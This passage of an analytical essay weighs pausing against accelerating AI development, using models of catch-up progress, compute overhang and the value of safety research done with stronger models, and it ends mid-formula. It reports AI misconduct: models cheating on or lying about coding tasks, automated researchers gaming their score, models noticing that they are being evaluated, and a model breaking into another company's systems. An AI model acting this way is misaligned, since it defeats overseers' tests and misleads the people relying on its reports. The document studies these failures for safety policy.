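Bostrom's assumptions also suggest that the date of a pause matters more than the general speed. A pause that begins once late time has started adds a late year, then loses 1 − d late years to catching up. The net gain is wd, which can't be negative when d is between 0 and 1. With d at 0.4 and w at 2.5, a one-year pause now loses the equivalent of half an early year, while the same pause in late time gains the equivalent of a full early year. In some of the cases Bostrom calculates, the best plan is to hurry towards AGI and pause once it exists. A supporter of that plan accepts that the overhang argument justifies speeding up, but the plan depends on a later pause that nobody has yet arranged.

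### Limits of the model

The model treats AI development as if one actor controlled it, but real policies involve several developers. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower overtakes a leading country that pauses alone for more than about twelve months. If both countries pause, growing compute reduces the time the follower would need to catch up after breaking the agreement, from twelve months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. A pause can therefore change who builds dangerous AI as well as when, and if the new leader is less careful, the delay may not be worth it. Racing has a similar hidden drawback if it provokes rivals into racing too.

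The model also assumes that everyone knows the dates. When the quantities are uncertain and related, putting their averages into the formulas can mislead. Suppose it is equally likely that d is 0.2 and w is 3 or that d is 0.8 and w is 1.5. Using the averages, 0.5 and 2.25, a one-year pause would lose about 0.125 early years. The true average loss is 0.35 early years, because developers catch up more in the case where late time is more valuable.

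The model leaves out the benefits of AI itself. Bostrom counts them, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom a safe superintelligence might save. Suppose that getting AI a year sooner brings benefits worth b early years. A pause then changes the total by 1 − w(1 − d) − bd and a speed-up by −1 + w(1 − s) + bs. If d equals s, these changes are still exact opposites, so a pause and a speed-up can't both do harm. With both shares at 0.5 and b at 0.4, the dividing line for w falls from 2 to 1.6, which makes a pause harder to justify and a speed-up easier.

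The formula errs in the opposite direction for very long pauses. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in five years, after two early years and three late ones, and w is 2.5. The time left is worth 9.5 early years. If governments paused AI for ten years and developers then caught up overnight, people would have ten early years and no late ones, which is slightly better. The formula would give a loss of 2.5, because it would subtract five late years when only three existed. Once a pause outlasts the original arrival date, developers cannot cancel the delay even by catching up completely, and each further year is a clear gain.

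### The quantities to estimate

To decide between a pause, a speed-up and the present pace, a person needs estimates of:

- the delay share, for a particular policy that ends in a particular way, and how much of the catching up would fall in late time;
- the speed-up share, including any extra chips and investment that early success would attract;
- the worth of a late year compared with a year spent on the models that exist now;
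- how quickly that worth changes as late years accumulate, and how many of them the present pace will leave.

Published estimates of delay rarely give these figures directly. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that if companies could use only 15% of their compute for capabilities research from January 2027, the intelligence explosion would come a year later. To get d, we have to divide that delay by the length of the pause. If governments lifted the cap after two years and the explosion still came a year late, d would be one half. If companies then used their recovered compute to make up six of those twelve months, d would be a quarter, and the pause would do harm at any w above 1.33.

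## How quickly AI progress would catch up after a pause

If developers stopped for a year and then resumed at their old rate, powerful AI would arrive a year late and the delay share d would be 1. If they jumped at once to the level they would have reached without the pause, d would be 0. Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts describes both cases as simplified models of a laboratory that temporarily stops enlarging its training runs. He thinks the real outcome would fall between them but doesn't know where.

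Estimating how good a model someone could have trained in 2018 with GPT-4's compute would help narrow the range. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, chips matter far more than methods, and a laboratory could skip several generations of models once it had enough chips. If it would have been much worse, a paused laboratory would first have to do the missing research. Stein-Perlman adds that a training run of 10^28 operations goes better if the laboratory did one of 10^27 a year earlier, and that each new model brings in revenue, recruits and data that help with the next. A pause interrupts much of this, so he thinks a complete return to the old trend is less realistic than it first appears.

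### Pauses in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in the history of technology. He went through several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries that mostly track a technology's cost and output, the other with 21 case studies of technical progress. He searched them for steady growth stopped by an outside cause, such as a war or a law, then a rapid return to the old trend because inputs had improved. He also looked at technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

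The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and the record then rose extremely fast for two years. It did not quite reach the old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

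Optical cables fit the pattern better, with a plateau and then a full return to trend, but the plateau had a technical cause: the next generation of cable needed three design changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts for reasons internal to the technology. Americans drank less after Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, than before it, so there is no sign that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though Heninger could find no usable price data. He also points to nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Its advocates hope that looser rules would cut construction costs about tenfold, to their earlier level. If they believed in a full overhang, they would extend the old trend to the present and expect costs to fall a million-fold.

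Heninger concluded that catching up after a pause is at least uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all.

Readers proposed another case, the treaties that limited battleship building between the world wars. Few ships were built under them, but aircraft kept improving, and the US Navy then grew from about 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Heninger checked and found something like an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He also found errors in the data, some as large as a factor of ten. A naval-history blogger pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without a treaty. The growth in tonnage therefore reflects the war more than the pause. Even the reader who argued hardest for the naval example, and who thought an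 AI overhang very likely, expected that a world that paused from 2030 to 2035 would still be behind in 2040 compared with one that had not paused.

Most of the several hundred graphs show no outside interruption, so they can't show what follows one. The most informative cases are those where an outside force stopped a technology while its main input kept improving for other customers. Heninger found only one clear case, the land speed record, and it partly caught up. His study is good evidence that full returns to trend are rare, but much weaker evidence about a technology whose inputs keep improving during the pause.

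### Whether the inputs would keep improving

A reader of the AI Impacts blog thought AI might be such a technology. The reader argued that progress in most fields is limited by research into the technology itself, so stopping the research stops progress. AI progress may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not AI research pauses.

Compute depends more on AI than jet engines did on record-breaking cars, which make up almost none of the jet engine market. AI makes up a large part of the market for advanced chips, and its share has grown. The sales figures behind Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* imply that buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. A pause that made investors doubt the future of AI would badly hurt chip-makers.

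RobertM, who argued that the benefit of gaining time should be presumed to outweigh the overhang, makes a fuller argument from this dependence. A sharp jump after a pause would be unsurprising if the pause held back one input while all the others grew as usual, but a pause lowers demand for nearly all of them. Many inputs also have to come in order. A company can't fill a data centre before a factory has made the chips, or learn from a large training run before it has finished. Working through an overhang after a pause might therefore take developers almost as long as the same progress would have taken without the pause.

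RobertM took the chip shortage of the time as strong evidence for this view. One critic drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that chips would keep improving throughout the pause. RobertM replied that manufacturers who had been cautious about expanding during a boom would be even more cautious if their biggest customers stopped buying. The critic attributed the shortage to physical limits on how fast anyone can build and to Nvidia's near-monopoly.

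If the critic is right about physical limits, chips would pile up during a pause, because manufacturers with a backlog of orders would keep producing through a dip in demand. But the same limits would prevent a building boom when the pause ended. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, and a very large data centre takes about two years to build. The danger would therefore come mostly from chips that already exist when the pause ends.

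How much compute overhang exists after a pause depends on what the pause forbids. Companies would still want chips to run existing models, and chip-makers have research commitments that last for years. One commenter thought a pause would deter people from joining the field only if it lasted at least five years and people expected it to continue. Another conceded that RobertM's logic works for a thorough pause in AI research, but thought a ban on only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem.

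RobertM doubts that a rebound would be fast enough to set safety research back, based on a comparison with the takeoff it would replace. If takeoff would have lasted two years and using up the accumulated compute also takes two years, safety researchers lose no time late in AI development. The overhang would do much damage only if it were used up within months, or a year at most.

The point is sound, but the doubt was easier to justify when people expected a slower takeoff and laboratories had fewer chips. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, chips already in place would matter, but a new data centre would come too late. Because compute there quadruples every year, a laboratory that started takeoff a year late could repeat its normal progress with an eighth of its chips instead of the usual half. If it still used half, it would progress faster. The research itself could still slow it down. In a July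 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results.

### A 32,000-fold jump in three years

The critic who disputed the chip shortage also estimated the size of the jump after a three-year pause. Nvidia would release three new generations of chip, each four times better than the last, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing. Algorithms had improved at least as fast as hardware, which gives another factor of 64. Companies would also be willing to spend more on a single run, and even if that amount only doubled each year, it would add a factor of 8. The three factors multiply to about 32,000.

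The hardware factor is much too high. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, or 3.3 times as much over three years. Even at the top of Epoch's range, 66% a year, the factor would be 4.6. Each generation of chips is far more powerful than the last, but also more expensive. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold in nine years.

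The factor for algorithms is better supported. It implies a fourfold improvement each year, which matches a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei recorded in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study behind the usual figure, found that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, a 23-fold improvement in three years. For the cost of running models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that algorithms improve about threefold a year, or 27-fold in three. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold a year once better data and later stages of training are included. That would be a thousandfold in three years, but Ho's 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so that figure is very uncertain.

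The spending factor is too low, at least for a world without a pause. The cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year, or 43-fold in three years, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total spending on compute has risen at a similar rate, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

These errors roughly cancel. An increase of 32,000-fold in three years is 32-fold a year. The compute in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and if methods improve between threefold and tenfold a year, effective compute grows between 15-fold and 50-fold. So the total reasonably describes three ordinary years of progress. The calculation therefore assumes that a pause would stop the large training runs and disturb almost nothing else, in which case d would be close to 0, but it gives no reason to believe this.

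A pause would probably disrupt hardware least, since people would still buy chips to run existing models. It would disrupt budgets most, because new models are much of what persuades investors to pay for the next ones.

Research on methods lies somewhere in between. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI agents can complete 50% of the time, which had been doubling every seven months. In the model, better methods come from experiments, and experiments need compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in task length. In one scenario, this delays agents that can do month-long tasks at that success rate from 2029 to 2033. The model assumes that AI can't speed up research without more chips. It also fits a general limit on compute better than a ban on large training runs, because such a ban would leave plenty of chips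 for small experiments.

Small experiments may not be enough, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the innovations they tested helped only a little. Most of the measured gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In one comparison that Ho describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Under a ban on large runs, gains like these would stay out of reach until the ban ended, and might then arrive together with the extra compute. But many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers coming out of a pause would need time to find out which of their untested methods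 worked.

As a rough example, suppose that training compute normally grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold a year, so effective compute grows 125,000-fold, or 5.1 orders of magnitude, in three years. If only a 100-fold gain, or two orders of magnitude, accumulates during a three-year pause, developers can recover about 1.2 years of progress when it ends. The other 1.8 years are a lasting delay, so d is 0.6. In the table, "half pace" means that three years bring as much improvement as a year and a half normally would.

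| During a three-year pause | Effective compute accumulated | Progress recovered | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve as usual; budgets double every year | about 26,000-fold | 2.6 years | 0.13 |
| Chips improve as usual; methods at half pace; budgets flat | about 100-fold | 1.2 years | 0.6 |
| Chips at half pace; methods at a quarter; budgets flat | about 10-fold | 0.6 years | 0.8 |

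The large uncertainty about how fast methods improve matters little. If they normally improve threefold a year instead of tenfold, the three values of d become 0.19, 0.65 and 0.82. The share of normal progress that continues during the pause matters much more. By the formula from the worked calculation, the pause in the first row does harm if a late year is worth more than about 1.15 early ones, while the pause in the last row does harm only if a late year is worth more than five.

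The table leaves out two factors. Developers would have missed three years of practice with large models, which would make d higher, while AI that speeds up AI research would make it lower. Even so, the first row looks like an extreme case, because it requires investors to double their budgets three years in a row for training runs that nobody is allowed to carry out. A ban on large runs alone would probably fall between the first two rows, and a broad pause on research and training would probably fall nearer the third.

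### How soon a smaller developer reaches a paused leader

Carlsmith estimated how soon a rogue developer would match a paused leader, which is a measure of how long a pause can hold if somebody ignores it, rather than of how quickly progress would catch up after the pause ends. The estimate uses the older halving time of eight months, and newer estimates of the halving time make the wait considerably shorter.

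| Compute needed for a given result falls each year by a factor of | Time to draw level with 10% of the leader's compute | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (halving every eight months) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 20 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

The two fastest rates come from Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Scher distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress, which people often call by the same name. Frontier progress is how much better methods help the leaders reach new abilities. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Carlsmith's question is about catch-up progress, which can be faster because followers know the ability is achievable and can train on the output of the leader's models (distillation). In an early example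 of distillation, a small language model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities with about 3% of the training compute.

For models released between 2023 and 2025, Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each level of a benchmark index. The median rate of decline in that compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expected a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

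A critic in the comments thought the method was unreliable because the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. Later models may also have been tuned to do well on benchmarks, and some of them need less compute in training because they use more when they answer. These are serious faults, but the critic agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress, and forecast that the compute needed would fall roughly thirteenfold in the following year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need about 11 months to catch up instead of 27.

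That would change Carlsmith's figures a lot if the rate carried over to a pause, but it may not. Scher's followers could learn from leaders who kept releasing better models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. The follower has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it needs a full year to make up a six-month gap. The model derives the 81% from the AI Futures Project's guesses about the lead and the catch-up time. Still, a paused leader offers nothing new to copy, and a follower that wants to go further has to do its own research with fewer chips.

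Fast catch-up progress is therefore a reason to doubt that a leaky pause could last many years. It is weaker evidence about d, because a developer who catches up to the paused frontier has not yet brought dangerous AI any closer than it was when the pause began.

### Short pauses and chip controls

Two brief pauses at OpenAI in 2026 were small tests of how quickly progress catches up. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra in September and had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so the pauses did not stop OpenAI from producing a newer model within about two months.

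We can't learn much about d from these episodes. At the usual rate, the compute in the largest training runs grows by only about 5% in twelve days, and nobody could distinguish recovery from a 5% shortfall from the ordinary differences between models. Much of the work on the new model may also have come before the pause. The company's investors, suppliers and rivals also had no reason to behave as they would in a pause of several years. The episodes do show that a laboratory can stop large training runs and restart them without obvious lasting damage, which slightly favours the view that restarts are quick.

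A longer natural experiment took place in 2025, when training compute grew little for reasons unrelated to policy. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and concentrated on improving a smaller model after its initial training. Ho observes that capabilities kept improving, and thinks better data probably explains this more than scale does. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore be only a partial pause. It would delay powerful AI by less time than the cap lasted, even if developers never caught up afterward, and they would still have the unused chips when it ended. But a cap would probably slow companies more than the 2025 slowdown in compute growth did, because they chose that path because it benefited them and could still run large experiments.

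Chinese laboratories have worked under US limits on chip sales for years. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. If Chinese developers as a whole had 7% of the leaders' compute, and the compute needed for a given capability halved only every eight months, the old rate, they would be about 31 months behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. The comparison is crude, because one data centre is not a country's whole supply and developers don't train a model on an entire data centre indefinitely. But the large difference between 31 months and eight suggests that followers catch up faster than the old rate implies. For example, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months using less training compute. Ho finds this less mysterious if DeepSeek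 relied heavily on distillation.

The Chinese case is an imperfect analogy for a worldwide pause because developers there had too few chips and could always learn from a leader that was still advancing. After a pause, everyone would have plenty of chips and nobody to copy. We could learn about d from the Chinese case only if the controls ended suddenly and we saw whether laboratories that had spent years working with few chips could use a great many at once.

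## Whether a year with stronger models is worth more than a year before them

The effect of a pause depends on how far developers catch up and on w, the number of early years that one late year is worth. Nobody has measured w directly, but there is some evidence on what determines it.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* sets out two hypotheses. The first is that dangers such as deception appear only in the strongest models and some safety techniques work only at that scale, so research far behind the frontier has limited value. This implies a high w. The second is that researchers can keep making significant advances with older models, and that work on capabilities contributes little to safety. This implies a w close to 1.

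### Testing on the models that matter

Nora Belrose based much of her 2023 case against a pause on the first hypothesis. She argued that people rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so engineers have to observe what it does, correct it and repeat. A pause would interrupt this process by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well.

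Belrose also treated the years before GPT-3 (2020) as a kind of pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the leading theoretical group of the time, has since admitted that its efforts failed. She expected a new pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

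A serious weakness of the comparison is that researchers before 2020 had no capable language model, whereas researchers in a pause starting now would keep the models of late 2026. One of Belrose's readers also objected that the early theorists' failure doesn't show that later methods work. Training may teach a model to play a nicer character without changing its goals.

Researchers clearly have more to learn from existing models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Researchers could spend a pause working on such failures, but they would have found it hard to study them properly in 2023, when models could seldom carry out long tasks. Bowkis and colleagues think this behaviour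 gets worse as tasks get harder, so stronger models may well reveal problems that nobody can study yet.

Newer models also suspect more often that someone is testing them, which makes their behaviour in evaluations less informative.

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have the real system, and in one version of his model they also test it each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. A system with a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 60% chance of failing each test. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

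### AI that does safety research

Stronger models can also do some of the research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI smarter than they are. On the experiment's scale, 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could.

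Two human researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 in five days. The copies worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The copies' best method scored 0.94 on maths tasks they had not seen and 0.47 on coding tasks. But the experiment used two small open models, and when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its commercial training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The copies tended to exploit quirks of their particular models and data. They also gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it had the strong model ignore its teacher and give that answer.

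A later experiment had more success in carrying results over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failings in AI models, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. The teams tested each method on open models with two to seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. For all ten failings, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the Claude teams had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

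Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failings. The AI teams beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an hour of AI research cost about $4, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which monitors caught cheating.

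Both experiments needed recent models as researchers, but most of the models those researchers studied didn't need to be recent. Chen and colleagues did run one early trial on a strong model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on around 2,400 examples. This brought the unfinished version close to the released model's scores on the same ten failings.

These results raise the worth of both an early year and a late one. Safety researchers could still use Opus 4.8 and other current models during a pause that started today, so w depends on how much more later models would help.

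A survey of technical workers by METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, gives a rough idea of the trend. It asked how much AI increased the value of their work and, separately, how much faster they worked. ClawdBytes' *Measuring the self-reported impact of early 2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026) reports that the median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable around March 2026, up from about 1.3 times a year before, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. If that forecast is right, a year of AI progress makes such work 1.25 to 1.8 times as productive as it was in 2026. The median respondent also reported working three times as fast, but METR had expected speed to rise more than value, because people shift towards tasks that are easy to automate and worth less.

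These are workers' own estimates, and not all of the workers are safety researchers. Controlled trials would be better evidence, but METR (2026) found them hard to run because developers avoid submitting tasks they might have to do without AI.

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* offers a guess that 6 to 12 months of better tools might make the work 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it was a year earlier. The writer, a safety researcher, had hoped for more before moving from toy models to real ones. After the move, experiments that used to take less than an hour took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret.

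### Research that AI may do badly

The experiments with Claude had clear scores to improve, but much of alignment research has no such measure. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute focus on tasks that have no clear test of success and where human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weak, safe model implies about a strong one. Another is combining many results into a single estimate of risk when the results share assumptions, so that one mistake could undermine them all.

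They expect AI to make these problems worse. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that people miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Physicists can usually discover an error through later experiments, but alignment researchers might discover theirs only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that automated research could make a dangerous AI look safe even if none of the AIs doing the research were trying to sabotage it. A year of research with stronger models might then produce many papers but leave people wrongly confident that a system is safe.

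People may still be needed to choose what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct AI agents that create benchmarks, and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. But Chen and colleagues found that starting the AI from a human researcher's idea did not improve its results. Both findings make sense if AI is already good at raising a given score and people are still better at deciding which score to raise. Anthropic's technical report on its own experiment similarly concludes that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

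A bottleneck like this limits w, however fast AI does everything else. Suppose AI does 70% of safety research ten times as fast as now, while the other 30% takes as long as before. A project that takes a year today would take 0.37 years, so research would go about 2.7 times as fast. Even if the 70% took no time, research would go only about 3.3 times as fast.

### Research that has to happen in order

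Nate Soares thinks the slow part is much larger than that. He argues that some research consists of steps that each depend on the one before, so extra researchers can't shorten it. In his example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. 900 of them split into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each need 25 years of continuous work. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal because it leaves too little time for those four pieces, even if the speedup gets all 900 of the other person-years done.

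Soares expects that many people could easily divide the work of observing how models behave, but that work needing new concepts is harder to divide. Sometimes, he argues, a field has to wait for a generation that grew up with better concepts. He doubts that a large team could have produced general relativity quickly. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* refers to this argument in its case against racing.

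If research of this kind determines the pace of progress, a year with stronger models is worth the same as a year before them, so w is 1. Any lasting delay is then good and any lasting acceleration is bad.

AI might shorten the sequence by thinking faster and by working in many copies at once. Carlsmith counts speed among the advantages of automated researchers, and he considers human researchers too scarce and slow to handle the harder versions of the problem. But fast AI researchers would still have to wait for long training runs and for people to check the results. Extra copies would also help only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* observes that research has more often been limited by a shortage of labour than by difficulty dividing up the work, but coordination may matter much more once AI makes labour abundant.

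The experiments with Claude don't settle the disagreement, because they tested the kind of research that Soares already thought was easy to divide. His figures are invented, and he supports the claim that theory is the bottleneck with history rather than measurements. The serial part could take a few years or several decades.

### How w changes with time

An early year is worth more while researchers have a backlog of useful work on existing models. In comments on a draft of Altman's 2023 post, Soares wrote that researchers would have many years' worth of alignment work to do if there were a pause at that point. More capable models have since added to the backlog. Researchers would gradually work through it during a long pause, so w would be higher in the tenth year than in the first. Carlsmith likewise expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for alignment research.

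Late years are also more dangerous. Bostrom warns that systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a war. People would have less time to react to mistakes, and those mistakes could do more damage. If a late year produced as much safety research as three early years, but its dangers cancelled out the value of one of them, w would be 2.

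The length of the late period also matters. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, Soares's post on serial research, guessed that each doubling of the time between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future.

If each doubling of the length of takeoff is worth 0.75% and, for illustration, an early year is worth 0.25%, then lengthening takeoff from one year to two is worth three early years, so w is 3. Going from two years to three is only 0.58 of a doubling, which makes w about 1.8. Going from four to five makes w about 1, and going from nine to ten makes it about 0.5. On this view, someone who expects takeoff to last a decade has little reason to give up early time to lengthen it.

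But extra time doesn't always bring diminishing returns. Suppose AI will be safe only if researchers solve four independent problems. With no extra time, they have a 50% chance of solving each one, and each extra decade halves the chance that a problem stays unsolved. The chance of solving all four is then about 6% with no extra time, 32% with ten extra years and 59% with twenty. The second decade adds slightly more than the first, because solving only three of the problems doesn't make AI safe.

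### What governments and companies did after 2023

People who argue for a high w also expect stronger models to frighten people into acting. The years since 2023 are a partial test of this, because models became much stronger and their dangers became easier to see.

There have been some responses. The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute funds work such as Bowkis and colleagues' paper. Several American states have passed laws on frontier AI. In August 2026, weeks after one of its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. The 28 human researchers Chen and colleagues recruited had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, so many probably joined the field after GPT-4 came out. But the sample is too small to show how fast the field grew, and it excluded anyone with less than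 a year's experience.

Binding limits are much rarer. Carlsmith thinks a company whose product might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and should not be allowed to proceed until a neutral body has certified the case. He writes that this is "vastly more than AI companies currently need to do". More than three years after GPT-4, the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement were still asking for the basic tools to slow AI down.

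Visible danger does seem to make people act, but slowly. Carlsmith expects political will to grow as AI affects more people's lives, and it may grow much faster once the danger is obvious. But if the late period lasts only a year or two, it could easily end before governments have made rules that work. The record since 2023 therefore gives only modest support to a high w, and someone who relies on a rapid government response needs a reason to expect governments to act faster in the next few years.

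### A plausible range

The evidence is consistent with values of w from a little below 1 to about 5. The low end is right if slow theoretical work limits how fast research can go, or if takeoff will be long and dangerous anyway. The high end is right only if the late period is short, there are good benchmarks for the failures that matter most, and AI reliably does nearly all the research. For w to be well above 5, AI would have to speed up even the parts of research that depend on difficult judgements, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

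Judging by the rough figures above, w seems most likely to be between 1.5 and 3 for a late period of one to three years. In that range, a three-year ban on large training runs that disturbed almost nothing else would do harm, because its threshold is about 1.15. A broad pause on research and training would help, because its threshold is five. If chips improved as usual but research slowed and budgets stayed flat, the threshold would be 2.5, so a pause could help or harm. A speed-up would help only if s were below a third when w is 1.5, or below two-thirds when w is 3.

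## Conditions under which the overhang argument stops applying

The estimates of d and w assume that AI would advance fairly gradually if nobody paused, and that spare compute is what would make progress abrupt. If that is wrong, pausing would do less harm and racing would bring less benefit. Either conclusion can also fail without the other. The argument against pausing holds only if inputs keep growing, the pause ends, progress rebounds quickly, and the damage from the rebound outweighs the time gained. The argument for accelerating holds only if there is early time to give up and using up spare compute turns it into late time.

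### Small gains that bring sudden power

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence probably has thresholds where a small gain in ability brings a large gain in power. Intelligence rose from chimpanzee level to human level gradually from one generation to the next, but quickly by evolutionary standards, and industrial civilisation then developed even faster. Other animals had no time to adapt meaningfully.

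An AI could cross such a threshold even if there were no spare chips. It might need a large share of the world's computing power to run, yet be smart enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster AIs could soon follow. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

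Gradualists reply that developers will build many intermediate systems first. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains a model of takeoff by Tom Davidson of Forethought. The model ranks AIs by the effective compute needed to train them, and compares an AI that could automate a fifth of the economy with one that could automate all of it. Suppose the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grows between 15-fold and 50-fold a year, developers would take between 2.4 and 3.4 years to get from the first to the second, unless AI speeds up the research.

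A gradualist can also question the comparison with apes. Evolution never selected chimpanzees' ancestors for their ability to do science, so that ability could appear late and all at once. AI companies, by contrast, constantly test their models for useful abilities and train them to have those abilities. Even if ability rises smoothly as a result, a small improvement can still bring a sudden gain in power. For example, a model that is slightly better at hacking than its predecessor may break into a network that no earlier model could.

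If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI capabilities will jump suddenly at some threshold, the argument for accelerating fails, because developers would lose time early on and still face the jump. The argument against pausing weakens, because it assumes that progress without a pause would be gradual. It still has some force, because crossing the threshold when more chips exist could produce more powerful AIs at once.

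### AI research that speeds itself up

One possible threshold is the point at which AI improves the software of its successors, which then improve the next generation faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers this loop. Better chips take years to manufacture and install, but a better model can start work on research almost immediately, so the loop needs neither new chips nor unused ones.

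Whether the loop accelerates depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays steady if r equals 1 and fades if r is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, with a fixed stock of chips, the pace of progress increases tenfold after

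0.9 / ((1 − 1/r) × g) years,

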